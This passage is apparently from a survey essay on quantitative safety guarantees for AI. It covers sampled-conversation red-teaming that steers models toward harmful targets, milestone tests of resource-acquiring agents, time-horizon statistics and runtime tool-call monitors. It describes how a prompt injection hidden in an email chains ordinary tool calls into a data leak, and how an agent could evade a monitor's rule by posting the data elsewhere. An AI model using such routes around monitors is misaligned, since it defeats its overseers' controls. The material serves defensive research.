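Liu and colleagues' second improvement, "safety persistence", has a logical problem. It requires that, with probability at least β, the next state is safe and keeps a given share of the current distance from the unsafe region. They say that the resulting bound, βᵏ, is better than pᵏ when β is greater than p. But a state can't be more likely to be safe with a margin than to be safe at all, so β never exceeds the true worst-case p. Estimation error must therefore explain why their estimate for β (0.79) is higher than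 their estimate for p (0.78).

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) samples whole conversations, so it doesn't have to combine results from separate turns. It connects similar questions in a graph and draws sequences of questions from it. One method picks questions at random, and another follows a path through the graph. An adaptive version tends to move closer to a harmful target when the model answers and further away when it refuses. A judge model checks whether any response reveals the target information, and the share of harmful conversations is used to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful conversation.

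Testing a language model on sampled conversations, with a judge labeling the responses, can bound the probability of a catastrophic response. This is the same approach as testing complete runs of a controller. For the worst model tested, the lower bound reached 70%. The result applies only to the chosen distribution of conversations, and the judge's errors can make it wrong. A real attacker can choose questions that this distribution almost never produces, so even a very low upper bound would not show that the model is safe from attack.

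### When success is the danger

Some evaluations test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so evaluators divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be inferred if the agent fails every time.

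One analysis used a published record of ten failures at each of four milestones, and required 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The record is enough to meet that requirement for 185 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

An agent that keeps its progress after a failure has more ways to succeed than one that must pass four milestones in a row. If all four milestones are equally hard, the highest success rate consistent with 40 failures is 8.8% per attempt. The probability of four successes in a row is then about 0.006%, so an agent that starts over after each failure needs many tries before the total risk reaches 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.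 An agent that can save files and notes may be closer to the case where progress is kept.

Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation doesn't test this assumption. The assumption could fail if the agent learns from earlier attempts.

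### Does success fall at a constant rate?

METR, a research organization, measures how agents' success depends on the length of a task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that it completes half the time. (This is a measure of ability, unlike the horizon of a guarantee.) Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. Its success rate on tasks of length t is then

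S(t) = exp(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate. This is the continuous version of the formula for independent failures. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

The measured ratios of 80% to 50% horizons are mostly below 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a ratio of at most 0.19. However, the confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the ratio would be 0.36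 at 8.5 hours, so this result doesn't rule out 0.32.

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but its overall success rate is 80% on 38-minute tasks and 50% on 156-minute tasks, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.24. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the easier group, so the failure rate appears to fall.

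Repeating each task helps separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a task both succeed with probability exp(−2λt), and one run of a task twice as long with the same λ succeeds with the same probability. The two probabilities remain equal after averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix doesn't change with length. In the example, two runs of a 78-minute task both succeed half the time, and one run of a 156-minute task also succeeds half the time.

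Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a declining failure rate. In the older of two data releases, for all five leading models, both runs in a pair succeeded more often than a constant rate predicts, which suggests that the rate rises during a task. The newer release gave mixed results, and the effect disappeared for tasks whose human completion times had been measured rather than estimated. The effect could also come from faults shared between runs, or from tasks whose difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time humans need. The data don't show whether the rate is constant.

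The choice of failure model matters most at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR's usual curve gives about 4 minutes when fitted to an 80% horizon that is 0.19 times the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues warn that their data are too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. These figures also describe task success, not safety. An agent can fail without doing damage, or complete its task and delete someone's files along the way.

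### Checking tool calls against formal rules

Developers can't verify the model, but they can put a safety filter between it and its tools, which checks each call before it runs.

*Soteria* (2026) uses two kinds of rule. A tool contract restricts a single call, regardless of what came before. A policy specification covers the whole trace, which is the sequence of calls with their arguments and results.

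Suppose a contract limits bank transfers to 1,000 euros. An agent could still make 50 transfers of 900 euros and move 45,000 euros in total. To prevent this, a monitor can store the sum s of all earlier transfers and block a transfer of amount a unless

s + a ≤ 5,000.

No permitted transfer takes the sum above 5,000, so the sum never exceeds that limit. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the one about vancomycin doses.

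Harm can also come from combining different actions. An agent's job may include reading confidential files and sending emails, but together these actions can leak a file. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction hidden in an email or web page can lead an agent through a series of tool calls that are each ordinary on their own. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, can express rules such as "after reading a confidential file, never email an outside address." To check this rule, a monitor needs to store only whether the agent has read such a file.

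If every call passes through the monitor, and the monitor blocks the first call that would break the rule, no trace can break the rule. This guarantee holds over many steps, but it covers only what the rule describes. The agent could still post the file's contents on a public website. A broader rule could block all outside communication after the agent reads a confidential file, but it would also stop much legitimate work.

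*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath et al., 2025) reports that its system, Agent-C, followed its rules in 100% of cases and caused no harm on several benchmarks. We should expect full compliance from a monitor that works correctly, but the harm result depends on whether the benchmarks include harms that the rules miss.

Writing the rules is another source of error. Both Soteria and Agent-C can use a language model to translate written policies into formal rules. If the translation is wrong, the monitor will enforce the wrong rule, so Soteria adds a validation step after the translation.

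Some systems check an agent's plan before it starts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found 15 that verify before execution, but most of these need a finite workflow specified in advance. An agent that chooses its next action after reading an unfamiliar web page has no such workflow.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach that would restore the missing parts. A guaranteed safe system would have a world model that describes its environment, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. In controller verification, these correspond to the plant's equations, the avoid property and the closed-loop verifier. The guarantee could be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a worst-case proof.

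Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very hard to get sufficiently accurate models and data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the necessary models of biology are far beyond the state of the art.

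Dickson's main objection is that a correct proof doesn't help if the model of the world is wrong, as in the toy cart example. Supporters reply that AI systems are rapidly getting better at mathematics and will soon make formal proofs much easier to produce. Those proofs would still depend on the model being right. AI could also help build better models, but someone would still have to measure the world to check them.

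Dalrymple and colleagues reply more convincingly that the world model doesn't have to be complete, because it can leave out irrelevant details and over-approximate the rest. This works for an aircraft that has to stay on a runway, but it's much harder for an agent that can send messages to anyone, because almost any detail of the world could become relevant. Deciding which reactions the model should allow for involves the same trade-off as choosing a disturbance bound.

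Learned world models don't yet solve this problem. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), learned models that a verifier can analyze are still a vision. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, since errors elsewhere in the system can still lead to unsafe decisions.

The best-known attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the British research agency ARIA started in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

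The programme has since cancelled the part that would have funded a team to develop specialized AI for this workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. His successor, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for this work has gone to tools for formal modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

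The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A firewall is much easier to verify than an agent because its code follows exact rules and can be checked without modelling the physical world. AI agents could write both the firewall and its proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof. A proof that passed would be valid even if the agents were unreliable, but it would guarantee only the firewall's behaviour, not the agents'.
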